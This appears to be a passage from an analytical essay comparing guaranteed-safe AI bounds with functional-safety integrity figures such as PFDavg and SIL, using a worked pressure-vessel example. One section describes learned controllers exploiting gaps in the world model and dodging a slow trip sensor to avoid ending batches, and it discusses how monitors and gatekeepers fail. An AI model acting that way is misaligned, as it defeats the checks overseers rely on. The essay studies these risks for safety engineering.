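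He gives the example of the Mars rover Perseverance, whose engineers used a verification tool to show that the landing software had no internal design errors. The proof did not cover the parachute, the atmosphere or a defective transistor in the computer. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, roughly half of which have failed.

Dickson expects the problem to be much worse for the threats that most concern AI researchers. He thinks that to prove a new DNA sequence is harmless, we would have to simulate the virus and a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell. We would also need to measure the body's initial state, and Google needed 1.4 petabytes of data to map one cubic millimetre of brain. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds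 also says the necessary biology is far beyond the state of the art.

Ammann, who now directs ARIA's programme, replied in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model doesn't have to be exact, only sound, meaning that all its predictions are true. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature is below 50 degrees without predicting the exact temperature. For a virus, she suggests checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, which requires a model of a tiny patch of cell membrane instead of a whole body. This check would also reject some useful gene therapies, but a model can overestimate risk and still be sound.

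This answers Dickson's demand for complete simulations. But somebody still has to establish that a sound model's claims about the world are true. Caution also weakens the bound. In the vessel example, if the developers allow for any upward probability up to 0.2, they are safe from the error at the start of this section, but they can prove only a bound of 0.00098. If they allow for anything up to 0.5, the limit for an endless batch is 1, which is no guarantee. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses as "risible" the claim that sound models will be tight enough to give useful results. That seems too harsh for a pressure vessel, but he may well be right about human biology.

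Another reply is that models can include their own uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues want the verifier to account for doubts about the model, so that a less reliable model produces a weaker guarantee. Martinez Suñe, responding to Dickson, likewise points out that the approach doesn't depend on proving a failure rate of zero, because the specification can be a limit on a probability. This works only for doubts that the developers have thought of. They can put a range on the chance of an upward move, but the model will include a runaway reaction only if they have considered that possibility.

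Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that objections like Dickson's apply to every safety strategy. Testing, for example, relies on deployment resembling the tests, and a world model at least makes its assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer a model to an unstated hunch. An inspector who sees that the model allows only moves of one step can ask about runaway reactions. But making assumptions explicit doesn't establish how much to trust the resulting number, and Lord Kelvin could not have listed an assumption about radioactivity.

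A bolder argument in the same paper is that an AI system can be seriously dangerous only if it can make complicated plans that reliably work. If such plans are possible, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible too. However, a verifier needs a model that covers everything the system might do, which is more than the dangerous system needs to carry out one plan. The dangerous system's model may also exist only inside a neural network, where nobody can audit it.

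Ammann removes part of the disagreement by narrowing the claim. She thinks the approach suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaotic behaviour doesn't dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she doesn't recommend it for chatbots. She would also add a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens and switches to a more cautious backup system if they diverge. Hatfield-Dodds supports such monitors but comments that a real guarantee would make them pointless. That isn't quite fair, because the guarantee depends on the world model being accurate, which is what the monitor checks. But he is right that anyone who needs the monitor does not yet have an unconditional bound.

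### The same objection to PFDavg

The trip's PFDavg also depends on a model, with a constant failure rate, perfect tests and a correct specification. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one of these assumptions is so wrong that the trip never works. The formula then gives

0.99 × 0.0044 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.014

This would take the trip out of the SIL 2 band. The objection therefore applies to functional safety too, but it has less effect there. The same doubt multiplies the trip's figure by about three and the controller's certified limit by about 600, mainly because the trip's figure was much more modest to begin with. For a SIL 4 function with a PFDavg of 0.00005, 1% doubt would raise the total 200-fold, which helps explain why the standard sets a limit on claims and adds so many rules on design and procedure.

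The trip's figure is also less sensitive to a wrong failure rate. Doubling the rate doubles PFDavg, while doubling the chance of an upward move made the controller's figure 58 times worse. The figure for redundant trips is more sensitive to error, since wrongly assuming that two channels are independent can make it 18 times too low. Plant staff can find an error in the failure rate by counting failed trips.

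### Controllers that seek out the model's errors

Nothing selects when a corroding valve fails, but a learned controller comes from a search for behaviour that scores well, and that search may favour behaviour that the world model is wrong about.

Suppose the verifier would accept any of 1,000 plans for running a batch, and each plan independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being dangerous because of a gap in the model. Someone who picks a plan at random has a 0.1% chance of picking a dangerous one. But gaps often make a plan look better than it is. For example, if the model leaves out a reaction that builds up pressure at high temperatures, running hot will seem to increase output without adding danger. In the worst case, a controller that picks the plan with the highest predicted output will choose a dangerous plan whenever there is one, and there is a 63% chance that at least one of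 the 1,000 is dangerous.

This can happen without the controller intending harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a similar effect in safety specifications as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A stand-in for "harm" may match our judgement in ordinary situations but fail when a capable system optimises against it. They conclude that a specification for such a system may need to be highly accurate, and the same reasoning applies to the world model.

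Human attackers already exploit gaps of this kind. Dalrymple and colleagues note that hackers have broken into formally verified systems by manipulating the hardware. In the Rowhammer attack, for instance, a program reads one row of memory cells so often that bits flip in the neighbouring row. A proof about software usually assumes that memory keeps its contents until a program changes them, so it does not cover a machine under this attack.

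Steve Omohundro, a co-author of that paper, argues in a comment on Ammann's post that every critical system needs a proof, because he expects powerful AI systems to find and exploit every safety or security vulnerability. But if he is right, those AI systems would also find the places where the model behind the proof is wrong. The model's average error rate would then be of little use, because the AI systems would not encounter errors at that rate.

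Ammann discusses limiting the system's freedom by having the verifier accept a solution only with a proof that it is the only correct one. The AI system can then either supply that solution or refuse, so it cannot choose among acceptable answers. In the example above, this would bring the chance of a dangerous plan back down to 0.1%. Where that is too strict, she suggests limiting how much choice the system has. But most control problems have many acceptable solutions, so the designers would have to add requirements until only a few were left.

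Optimisation can also undermine the trip. Every time the trip opens, it ends a batch, so training a controller for output rewards it for avoiding trips. The controller can do this safely by keeping the pressure down. But if the trip's sensor responds slowly, the controller may instead learn to let the pressure rise and fall too quickly for the sensor to register. If half of all demands were like this, the trip would miss at least that half, but its calculated PFDavg would still be 0.0044.

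## Whether the AI bound is an integrity requirement

The trip's PFDavg and the controller's certified limit both depend on a model, so being conditional doesn't distinguish them. To count as an integrity figure, the certified limit must measure safety integrity. Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)* reproduces the standard's definition of safety integrity as the probability that a safety-related system satisfactorily performs its safety functions "under all the stated conditions within a stated period of time".

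Four tests follow from this definition and from the way engineers use the figure:

- **Whose failure does the number count?** It should be the failure of an identified system to perform an identified function.
- **Does it include faults in the equipment as built?** A system that has broken down isn't performing satisfactorily, and neither is one with a design mistake.
- **What observation would refute it?** If the conditions and the period are known, people can run the system and count its failures.
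- **Can engineers use it in a risk calculation?** They multiply PFDavg by a demand rate to get a hazard rate.

PFDavg itself doesn't fully pass the test about faults, because its formula excludes mistakes in the specification, which the standard addresses through rules on design and procedure.

The AI claim also contains two numbers that are easy to confuse. One is the limit in the specification, such as ARIA's example of 0.0001. The other is the value the verifier proves, which for the vessel is 0.000017 per batch.

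### As a functional requirement

ARIA puts the 0.0001 inside the specification, so a controller in perfect working order can cause some harm and still meet it. On the vessel, a controller that never breaks down may still let the pressure reach the trip point in one batch in 59,049. The equipment works properly in that batch, but the pressure happens to rise more often than usual.

If the true chance of an upward move is 0.2 instead of 0.1, every copy of the controller will miss its limit. This is a systematic failure in the standard's terms, because technicians will find no broken part to replace and the developers will have to correct the model and probably redesign the controller.

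However, this error has random effects, like the software faults Ladkin describes. The wrong probability is present in every batch, but only about one batch in 1,000 reaches the trip point.

Car makers have a separate standard for this kind of problem, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality". It covers hazards that arise when equipment works as designed but the design isn't good enough, whereas ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. For example, an emergency braking system might mistake a pedestrian in a bulky costume for a bush, even though its camera and computer are working properly. The specification may have overlooked such pedestrians, or the software may be unable to recognise them.

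The controller's excursions fit this description well. ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), lists ISO 21448 among the standards that already have content on AI.

One objection is that the standard defines failure broadly. Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* discusses a note to the definition that allows engineers to specify some functions "in terms of behavior to be avoided", so that the function fails if the behaviour occurs. Keeping the pressure below the trip point is a function of this kind. Every excursion above that point would then be a failure, even if all the equipment worked correctly, and a limit on excursions would look like an integrity figure.

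The answer partly depends on how the engineer writes the requirement. Consider two versions:

- The controller shall keep the pressure below the trip point in every batch, and may fail to do so in at most one batch in 10,000.
- The controller shall keep the probability that the pressure reaches the trip point below 0.0001 per batch.

The number is an integrity figure in the upper version and part of the function in the lower one, although the same plant records could satisfy both. In practice, the versions differ in which causes count. A batch ruined by a dead sensor counts against the allowance in the upper version. The vessel's certificate doesn't cover dead sensors, so it can support only the lower version, and only while the controller is in working order.

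### As an integrity requirement

The best argument for treating the bound as an integrity figure relies on the words "stated conditions". A supplier's PFDavg applies only within a specified range of temperatures and supply voltages, and nobody calls it false when a trip fails in a fire that exceeds that range. The world model could be seen as an unusually detailed list of such conditions. Electropedia's *safety integrity* (2017), an entry in IEC's online vocabulary, includes "a stated operational environment" in its definition.

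The certified limit can also be converted to a PFH. According to a note in the standard, quoted in *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, engineers can approximate the PFH of a last layer of protection by dividing the probability that it fails within a period by the length of the period. The certificate limits this kind of probability. If the vessel runs all year, each of its 1,000 batches lasts 8.76 hours, and the certified limit is equivalent to 1.9e-6 per hour, within the SIL 1 band. ARIA's 0.0001, applied to each batch, is equivalent to 1.1e-5 per hour, which is slightly too high even for SIL 1.

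Developers can also include hardware faults. Dalrymple and colleagues intend the guarantee to cover the AI agent and its physical, hardware and software components. One approach they discuss builds larger systems from sensors, actuators and microprocessors that each come with a proof based on physics.

Suppose the computer running the vessel's controller fails dangerously at a rate of 1e-5 per hour, and each failure sends the pressure to the trip point. This adds 0.000088 per batch to the certified 0.000017, for a total of about 0.000105. The certified figure was well below the limit of 0.0001, but the total is slightly above it, and the computer contributes 84% of that total.

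But treating the whole world model as a set of stated conditions poses a problem. Suppose a supplier sold the trip with a PFDavg of 0.0044 "on condition that its failure rate is 1e-6 per hour", and the rate turned out to be 3e-6. We would say the supplier's figure was wrong, not that the plant had used the trip under the wrong conditions. The failure rate is an assumption in the calculation, not a condition of use like the temperature range.

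One way to tell them apart is to ask whether somebody can check the condition without finding out how well the equipment works. Somebody can check with a thermometer that the feed is between 15 and 35 degrees. But the 0.1 chance of an upward move depends on what the controller does as well as how the vessel responds, so checking it means checking whether the controller works.

This affects what could refute the bound. If the bound is correct, fifty vessels should produce at most 0.85 demands a year on average, and the chance of five or more in a year is less than 0.2%. If the true upward probability is 0.2, they would produce about 49 a year. If the 0.1 is a stated condition, even 49 demands would show only that the condition didn't hold, so no record from the plant could refute the bound. If the developers instead claim that the bound holds for a particular catalyst and range of feed temperatures,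 49 demands would refute it. That claim would have the same form as an integrity figure, but the proof alone could no longer support it.

The certificate and PFDavg also tend to cover different causes of failure. PFDavg leaves out most design errors, while the vessel's certificate covers errors in the controller's design but not errors in the world model or breakdowns. The standard's software part already recommends formal proof at the higher levels, so a certificate may be most useful as evidence about design, alongside a conventional hardware figure.

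### As a limit on tolerable risk

Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode society's criteria for acceptable risk. The equivalent in functional safety is tolerable risk, which IEC defined in a 1997 draft as risk that is accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". (TR 5469 refers to the current state of the art instead.)

Engineers set the tolerable risk before they assign any integrity level. CENELEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2024) applies once they have assessed the risk and chosen a safety function. It has separate entries for the tolerable risk limit, the demand rate, the target failure measure, how often people are exposed to the hazard, and whether they can avoid harm.

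The vessel shows why these have to be separate. Suppose the company accepts a 0.0001 chance per year that a failure to vent injures someone. A worker is near the vessel 10% of the time, and half of the failures that happen then would injure the worker. The company can therefore accept up to 0.002 failures to vent per year (0.0001 divided by 0.1 and by 0.5). With one demand a year, the target PFDavg is also 0.002. This target is in the SIL 2 band, but the trip's actual PFDavg of 0.0044 is more than twice as high.

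ARIA's number is also a typical size for a tolerable-risk limit. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects limits from many fields, and one in 10,000 appears several times. American rules use it for the risk to the public from a space launch, the yearly chance of core damage in a reactor, and the lifetime risk to people who live near a source of air pollution. These limits cover different outcomes and very different periods. A limit of one in 10,000 per batch allows the vessel 70,000 times as many harmful events a year as the same limit spread over a 70-year lifetime.

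This reading suits the limit in the specification, but not the value that the verifier proves. People choose the limit of 0.0001, and no observation can refute their choice, although an accident may change their minds. The proved value of 0.000017 is a prediction about the vessel, and the company can compare it with what it is willing to accept.

### As a demand rate

The proved value can be used in the trip's risk calculation. With 1,000 batches a year, it limits demands on the trip to 0.017 a year, if the world model is right and nothing breaks. TR 5469 gives an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system as an example of AI that affects a safety function from outside.

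However, engineers can't take full credit for such a low rate if they haven't designed the control system as a safety-related system. Under IEC 61508, the dangerous failure rate they claim for it can't be lower than 1e-5 per hour, or about 0.088 a year. This is also the upper end of the SIL 1 band, so anyone who wants to claim a lower rate has to treat the control system as safety-related and follow the rules that come with a SIL.

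The cap makes a considerable difference to the vessel. The table uses the company's original target of at most 0.005 failures to vent per year. The last column shows how often the vessel would fail to vent if the true chance of an upward move were 0.2 and the trip only just met its requirement.

| Basis for the demand rate | Demands per year | PFDavg needed | SIL needed | Failure to vent if the model is wrong |
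|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumption | 1 | 0.005 | SIL 2 | Once in 205 years |
| Cap on control systems | 0.088 | 0.057 | SIL 1 | Once in 18 years |
| Certified limit | 0.017 | 0.30 | None | Once in 3.5 years |

If the company took full credit for the certificate, it could install a trip that fails on 30% of demands. The same error in the world model would then increase the demands on this weak trip. The cap reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, because a trip that barely suffices for the capped rate would still miss the company's target by a factor of eleven.

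It is debatable whether the cap strictly applies. The cap concerns failures of the control system, and Omron's explanation also describes demands caused by such failures, but a learned controller can cause a demand while working as designed. Still, it would be strange to allow more credit for the normal behaviour of a neural network than for the hardware of an ordinary controller, whose failure rate engineers can estimate from experience.

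As a demand rate, the bound belongs with the assumptions about demands, not in the functional or integrity requirements of the trip's specification.

### The gatekeeper

A gatekeeper differs from a controller because its purpose is to stop another system from causing harm. Dalrymple and colleagues describe arrangements where the AI system can't act on the world directly and a verifier has to approve each output.

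Suppose the vessel has a gatekeeper that checks every heating command. If a command is unsafe, the gatekeeper blocks it and hands control to a simple backup that cools the vessel. This fits the definition of a safety function because it has a specified hazardous condition, an action and a safe state. Each unsafe command is a demand, and approving one is a dangerous failure.

If the controller proposes 20 unsafe commands a year and the gatekeeper wrongly approves one in 1,000, the vessel receives 0.02 unsafe commands a year. The company can test the approval rate by submitting commands it knows to be unsafe. If the gatekeeper blocks 3,000 such commands in a row, and they are representative, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000.

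With 20 demands a year, the engineers have to use the PFH column, where an approval rate of 0.001 gives 0.02 failures a year, or 2.3e-6 per hour. That is only SIL 1, although 0.001 would be SIL 2 in the low-demand column. The approval rate is also what Ladkin calls a pfd, not a PFDavg, because the gatekeeper is running when it gives the wrong answer. Breakdowns need a separate calculation, but they matter less if the heater can't receive any command without approval, because a broken gatekeeper then blocks every command.

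Blocking everything is safe only if the backup works. IEC's 1997 draft notes that in some situations a safe state exists only while control continues. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a moving car, whose controller can't simply be switched off. They want a trustworthy backup that can bring the car to a safe state. Their design for a driverless car also includes a monitor of the world model, like the one Ammann suggests, and a backup with fewer safety rules and weaker assumptions about the surroundings. The monitor resembles a conventional trip, except that it responds to a mismatch between the model and the road rather than to high pressure.

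A gatekeeper that relies on a world model will not approve unsafe commands at a constant rate. If the model leaves out a reaction that occurs at high temperatures, the gatekeeper will approve every command whose only danger is that reaction. If ten of the controller's 20 unsafe commands each year are of this kind, at least ten a year will reach the vessel, 500 times the original estimate. The 3,000 test commands wouldn't reveal the problem if the people who wrote them didn't know about the reaction either.

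Rausand lists four characteristics that a layer of protection should have, and they are a useful check on the gatekeeper:

- **Specificity.** Each layer deals with one hazardous event. A gatekeeper that has to prevent every kind of harm is much broader than this, but the vessel's gatekeeper could have a separate requirement for overpressure.
- **Independence.** No common cause should disable two layers. If developers train the controller in the same world model that the gatekeeper uses, one error in the model can make the controller propose a dangerous command and the gatekeeper approve it.
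- **Dependability.** The design has to address both random and systematic failures. A proof that the gatekeeper's code is correct covers only some of these.
- **Auditability.** People should be able to check the layer regularly. Certificates and readable world models are a real advantage here.

The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose partly separates functional requirements from integrity requirements. Its cut-off is functional because it determines which actions to block. Their δ is more like an integrity requirement because it limits the probability that misleading data ever make the guardrail's estimate of harm too low. But δ covers the whole time the system runs, so engineers can't multiply it by a number of demands, and it rests on the assumption that the true theory is among the theories the guardrail considers.

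### Existing guidance on AI in safety functions

TR 5469 doesn't offer a SIL for AI. It is a technical report, which provides information instead of requirements, and it notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI. It classifies AI by how people use it:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example from the vessel |
|---|---|---|
| A | Works inside the safety-related system | A learned gatekeeper |
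| B | Helps only during development | An AI system that searches for certificates |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | The learned controller |
| D | Is outside and can't affect it, because of sufficient separation | A learned system that only schedules deliveries |

The report also divides the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I technology under existing standards, but they need additional methods for Class II. For Class III, no known methods reduced the risk enough when the report came out. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. If the vessel's controller is in Class III, the report has no adequate set of methods for it, even at level C. At levels A to C, the classification covers only AI that has finished learning before it goes into service. The vessel's proof fits this restriction because it is for a fixed controller.

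A good certificate might help move a controller from Class III to Class II. TR 5469 doesn't propose this, but it does suggest a related technique, in which a conventional safety function restricts an AI controller to a safe range of actions. Simple limits can be so tight that the controller merely imitates them, so the report suggests barrier functions. These are closely related to the vessel's certificate and show that a system can't leave its safe region under given worst-case assumptions. The report also describes a robust architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to improving only the quality of the AI, which is a good argument for keeping the trip.

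The report relies on testing for statistical evidence. If the test data are sufficiently similar to what the system will encounter, a test set can give a confidence interval for the maximum error rate, but not a hard upper limit. Where absolute proof isn't possible, the report derives acceptable failure rates from the targets for the whole system and uses incident records as continuing evidence. It has no procedure for converting a model-relative bound into a PFDavg or PFH.

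ISO and IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, to add requirements to this guidance. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, found no generally agreed norms for good safety practice with AI and recommends alternative safety arguments where developers can't follow the methods in conventional standards. A certificate could be part of such an argument, but assessors would still have to judge the world model.

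### The vessel's requirement in separate sentences

The original requirement for the controller was a single probability, proved in the world model. An engineer could replace it with the following sentences.

- **Controller, functional:** With the current catalyst, a feed at 15 to 35 degrees and a starting pressure at or below the set point, the controller in working order shall let the pressure reach five steps above the set point in no more than one batch in 50,000.
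- **Controller, integrity:** The controller shall lose this ability, from any cause, no more than once in 100,000 hours.
- **Trip, functional:** When the pressure reaches five steps above the set point, the trip shall open the relief path within 500 milliseconds.
- **Trip, integrity:** The trip shall have a PFDavg below 0.005 and meet the other requirements of SIL 2.

The certificate supports only the controller's functional sentence, and only if the developers can show that the chance of an upward move is at most 0.1 under the listed conditions. The integrity sentence needs evidence about the controller's computer, sensors and software. The controller has no SIL because the company claims no more for it than the cap allows.

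If each loss of control causes one demand, the two controller sentences allow about 0.11 demands a year. A SIL 1 trip would then be enough, but SIL 2 leaves room for error. If the true chance of an upward move is 0.2, demands rise to about 1.1 a year, but with the trip's actual PFDavg of 0.0044, failures to vent would still occur only about once in 215 years.

With separate sentences, the engineers also know what to do after a demand. The demand counts against the functional requirement if the controller was working, and against the integrity requirement if something had broken. Fifty vessels should have at most about one demand a year with a working controller and four with a faulty one. If they have 49 with a working controller, better maintenance won't help, and the developers need to correct the model.

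Other guaranteed-safe AI proposals need different treatment, depending on what their number describes.

| Proposal | What the number describes | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| A certified controller with an independent trip | How often a working controller causes a demand | Functional requirement for the controller, demand rate for the trip |
| A certified controller with nothing behind it, such as a driverless car | How often the system itself causes harm | Integrity requirement, if it includes breakdowns and can be tested in use |
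| A limit on harm chosen by public deliberation | How much risk people accept | Tolerable risk |
| A gatekeeper or guardrail | How often it approves an unsafe action | Integrity requirement |
| A proof that software has no security flaws of a given type | Usually no probability, because the proof excludes the flaw altogether | Functional requirement |

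## What would give the AI bound the standing of an integrity figure

Some AI systems, such as driverless cars, have no separate trip system to back them up, so their developers cannot treat the bound on harm as a demand rate and rely on another device for the remaining risk reduction. The bound would have to serve as an integrity figure. It would need to be stated per unit of time and supported by measurements that justify the world model, with a procedure for when the measurements or the model go out of date. The vessel is a simple example of what this involves.

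### Choosing the unit

PFH is a rate per hour, but ARIA's example limit of 0.0001 doesn't specify a time period. For small probabilities, developers can convert a limit to an hourly rate by dividing it by the number of hours it covers.

| The limit of 0.0001 applies to each | Equivalent per hour | Band in the PFH column |
|---|---|---|
| Action, at one action a minute | 6e-3 | None |
| Hour | 1e-4 | None |
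| Day | 4.2e-6 | SIL 1 |
| 30-day deployment | 1.4e-7 | SIL 2 |
| 10,000-hour deployment | 1e-8 | SIL 3, at the boundary with SIL 4 |

The top row allows a harmful event about once a week, which is 600 times the maximum rate allowed even for SIL 1. A system that acts once a minute takes 600,000 actions in 10,000 hours, so to reach the bottom row, its developers would need to limit the probability of a harmful event to about 1.7e-10 per action.

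Short deployments can make a limit look stricter than it is. A developer who renews a 30-day deployment every month, with a limit of 0.0001 each time, accepts a risk of about 0.0012 a year.

The developers also have to define the event that the bound covers. ARIA's limit applies to the number of people harmed, while PFH measures the rate of dangerous failures, many of which hurt nobody. If one failure in 20 injures someone, as in the earlier example of the worker near the vessel, a limit of 1e-8 injuries per hour allows 2e-7 failures per hour. That is a SIL 2 target, although 1e-8 would look like SIL 3 if it were read as a PFH.

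### Checking the model against the plant

The vessel's certificate assumes that each move is upward with a probability of at most 0.1 and that the pressure never jumps. Demands on the trip are too rare to test these assumptions, since one vessel should have about one every 59 years. But at 100 moves a batch, one vessel makes 100,000 moves a year, and the company's fifty vessels make five million.

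In conformance testing, engineers give the plant and the model the same inputs and check that the model allows everything the plant does. A single jump of two steps would refute the vessel's model. To check a probability, they have to count how often the event occurs. If 9,500 of one vessel's 100,000 moves are upward, the developers can be 95% confident that the average probability is below 0.097, which supports the figure of 0.1. If they count 10,000 upward moves, the true value could easily be slightly above 0.1. The developers should therefore certify a somewhat higher probability than they expect to find.

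Developers can also score the model as people score weather forecasts, by the probability it assigned to what happened next. The score is a running measure of the gap between simulation and reality.

However, all these methods mainly measure the model's accuracy in the states the plant is usually in. Of the five million moves a year in the fifty vessels, only about eight start one step below the trip point. If the reaction speeds up at that pressure, so that the next move is upward with a probability of 0.5, the chance of a demand is nearly five times the certified limit. The average probability of an upward move, taken over all moves, would still be 0.1 to several decimal places.

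The score can even favour the worse model. If a runaway reaction occurs once in 10,000 batches, one vessel has a 90% chance of going a year without one. Until one occurs, a model that leaves out runaway reactions scores slightly better than one that includes them, because it assigns no probability to an event that hasn't happened.

In the exploding-bandit game, too, the limit that Bengio and colleagues tested owed its good overall record mostly to the safer arms.

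Developers can partly correct for this by deliberately creating the rare conditions. They could start six test batches in each of the fifty vessels one step below the trip point, just after a proof test, when the trip is least likely to have a hidden fault. About 30 of the 300 first moves will be upward if the model is right, compared with about 150 if the true probability there is 0.5. This method works only for conditions that somebody has thought to test.

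### Watching the assumptions during operation

Measurements made before deployment can go out of date, for example when a supplier changes the catalyst. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a run-time monitor and backup to deal with such changes. ARIA's 2026 thesis adds a certificate that covers the main controller, the monitor and the backup together.

On the vessel, the monitor could count upward moves. For example, it could check every ten batches (1,000 moves) and switch to the backup if 140 or more of those moves were upward.

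| True chance of an upward move | Expected count in 1,000 moves | Result of one check |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | False alarm less than once in 20,000 checks |
| 0.2 | 200 | Missed detection less than once in a million checks |

The fifty vessels would have one false alarm every five or six years. If someone loads the wrong catalyst, the monitor will almost certainly detect it within ten batches, and the chance of a demand on the trip during that time is about 1%. Without the monitor, the same mistake would cause about one demand a year until somebody noticed.

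The monitor is itself a safety function. It responds to a hazardous condition, the failure of the model's assumption, by switching to the backup, which cools the vessel. Each failure of the assumption is a demand, and each missed detection is a dangerous failure. Technicians can measure the monitor's own failure rate by proof-testing it with recorded data that has too many upward moves.

This monitor would be useless against a runaway reaction, which would reach the trip point before the monitor had anything to count. It would also miss a reaction that speeds up only near the trip point. If the backup's design relies on the same model as the main controller, both can fail for the same reason, so the backup should depend on as little of the model as possible.

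It is also easy to monitor the wrong thing. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the fuel pumps, and the aircraft used the one with the higher health rating. That computer produced the right commands but couldn't send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system suppressed its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check conditions that matter to the safety of the whole system, such as fuel in the right tanks, because the mistake is often in the specifications of individual components.

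*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) shows what counting a monitor's failures involves. The monitor is in a driverless car, where it checks each planned manoeuvre and either allows it or intervenes. The car logs every check, and analysts later decide what the monitor should have done.

If the monitor allowed the manoeuvre, analysts can usually tell from the recording whether it was safe. If the monitor intervened and the car braked, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. The analysts have to simulate what would have happened without braking, so the count of false alarms depends on another model.

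Salako and Muhammad's illustrative log has 50,000 checks, with two false alarms and two missed detections. The miss rate per check is 0.00004, but most checks don't require an intervention. If only 40 did, the monitor missed one in 20 of those. An engineer should compare this second rate with a target for failures per demand.

### A channel that might be perfect

Operating experience alone can't support very small figures, and a proof depends on its model. Littlewood and Rushby offer a way to combine the two that grew out of work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station.

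Sizewell B has two systems that can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software and was required to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so its designers might plausibly claim that it has no design faults.

Engineers can't simply multiply the failure probabilities of two ordinary channels, because some demands are harder than others, and a demand that defeats one channel is more likely to defeat the other. Littlewood and Rushby instead use the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. Whether it is imperfect doesn't vary from one demand to the next. So if we know this probability and the complex channel's probability of failure, a failure of the complex channel on a particular demand doesn't change the probability that the simple one is imperfect,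 and we can multiply the two.

They also make the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect simple channel fails whenever the complex one does. The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + P(complex channel fails) × P(simple channel is imperfect)

C is the probability of a fault common to both channels, such as a misunderstanding of what the system must prevent. It must also account for any other link between the assessors' beliefs about the two channels. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 0.00001 for C, because British assessors commonly reject much smaller figures for any system. With 0.001 for the complex channel and 0.01 for the simple one, the total is 0.00002.

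A formal proof is strong but not conclusive evidence that a channel is perfect, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby think assessors could credibly put the probability of imperfection between one in 100 and one in 10,000 for a simple, highly assured channel.

The vessel's certified controller could not be the simple channel. Even if its model is right, it may let the pressure reach the trip point in one batch in 59,049, so it isn't perfect in this sense. A better candidate is a short, proved rule that blocks heating whenever the pressure is three or more steps above the set point. Suppose this rule works alongside a learned gatekeeper that approves one in 1,000 unsafe commands, and either can block a command.

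| Doubt about the world model | C | P(rule is imperfect) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, affecting only the rule | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| 10%, affecting only the rule | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.00011 |
| 1%, affecting both the rule and the gatekeeper | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Even with 10% doubt about the rule, the figure is still useful if that doubt doesn't also apply to the gatekeeper. But if the developers trained the gatekeeper in the same world model that the proof uses, the doubt belongs in C, and the proof adds almost nothing. For this argument to help, they need at least one channel whose evidence comes from outside that model.

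*Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, by Littlewood and Povyakalo, develops a version for assessors who can state only how confident they are in each figure. The assessors multiply the claims and add the doubts. If they are 95% confident that the complex channel fails less than once in 10,000 demands, and 90% confident that the simple one has less than a one in 10,000 chance of being imperfect, they can be 85% confident that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. But a 15% doubt is far too large for an engineer to use the one in 100 million figure in a hazard calculation.

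### Starting from partial confidence

A proof can also reduce the testing a system needs. The usual Bayesian calculation starts from a complete prior, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Assessors rarely know enough for that. They may be able to say only that they are 80% confident the rate is below one in 1,000, to use an example from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). Conservative Bayesian inference takes the most pessimistic result across all the priors that fit such a statement.

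Suppose that, because of a proof, assessors are 90% confident that the vessel's gatekeeper approves no more than one unsafe command in 100,000. They want to be 95% confident that it approves no more than one in 1,000. If the gatekeeper blocks n unsafe commands in a row, the formula that Salako and Muhammad give for a record without failures is

confidence = 0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.99999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ)

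The most pessimistic prior puts 90% of the probability at a failure rate of exactly one in 100,000, the worst rate that fits the assessors' belief. It puts the other 10% just above one in 1,000, because of all the rates that would make the claim false, that one is the hardest to rule out with a run of successes.

The confidence reaches 95% after 755 commands. Without any prior confidence, the assessors would need about 3,000. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that high prior confidence could reduce the testing needed for a driverless car to a feasible level.

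The saving depends heavily on the prior, though. Assessors who start with 80% confidence need 1,573 commands, and those who start with 50% need 2,973. Those who start with 95% need none, because they already have the confidence they set out to establish. An assessor should therefore ask how much of the prior comes from the proof and how much from optimism about the world model.

The formula also assumes that the outcomes are independent, with the same chance of failure each time. Salako and Muhammad accept that this is approximate at best, since one check often closely resembles the last. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that without enough prior confidence, a growing record of successful tests can eventually lower an assessor's confidence in the system. This is because a very long run of successes is also what we would see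 if every test repeated the one before.

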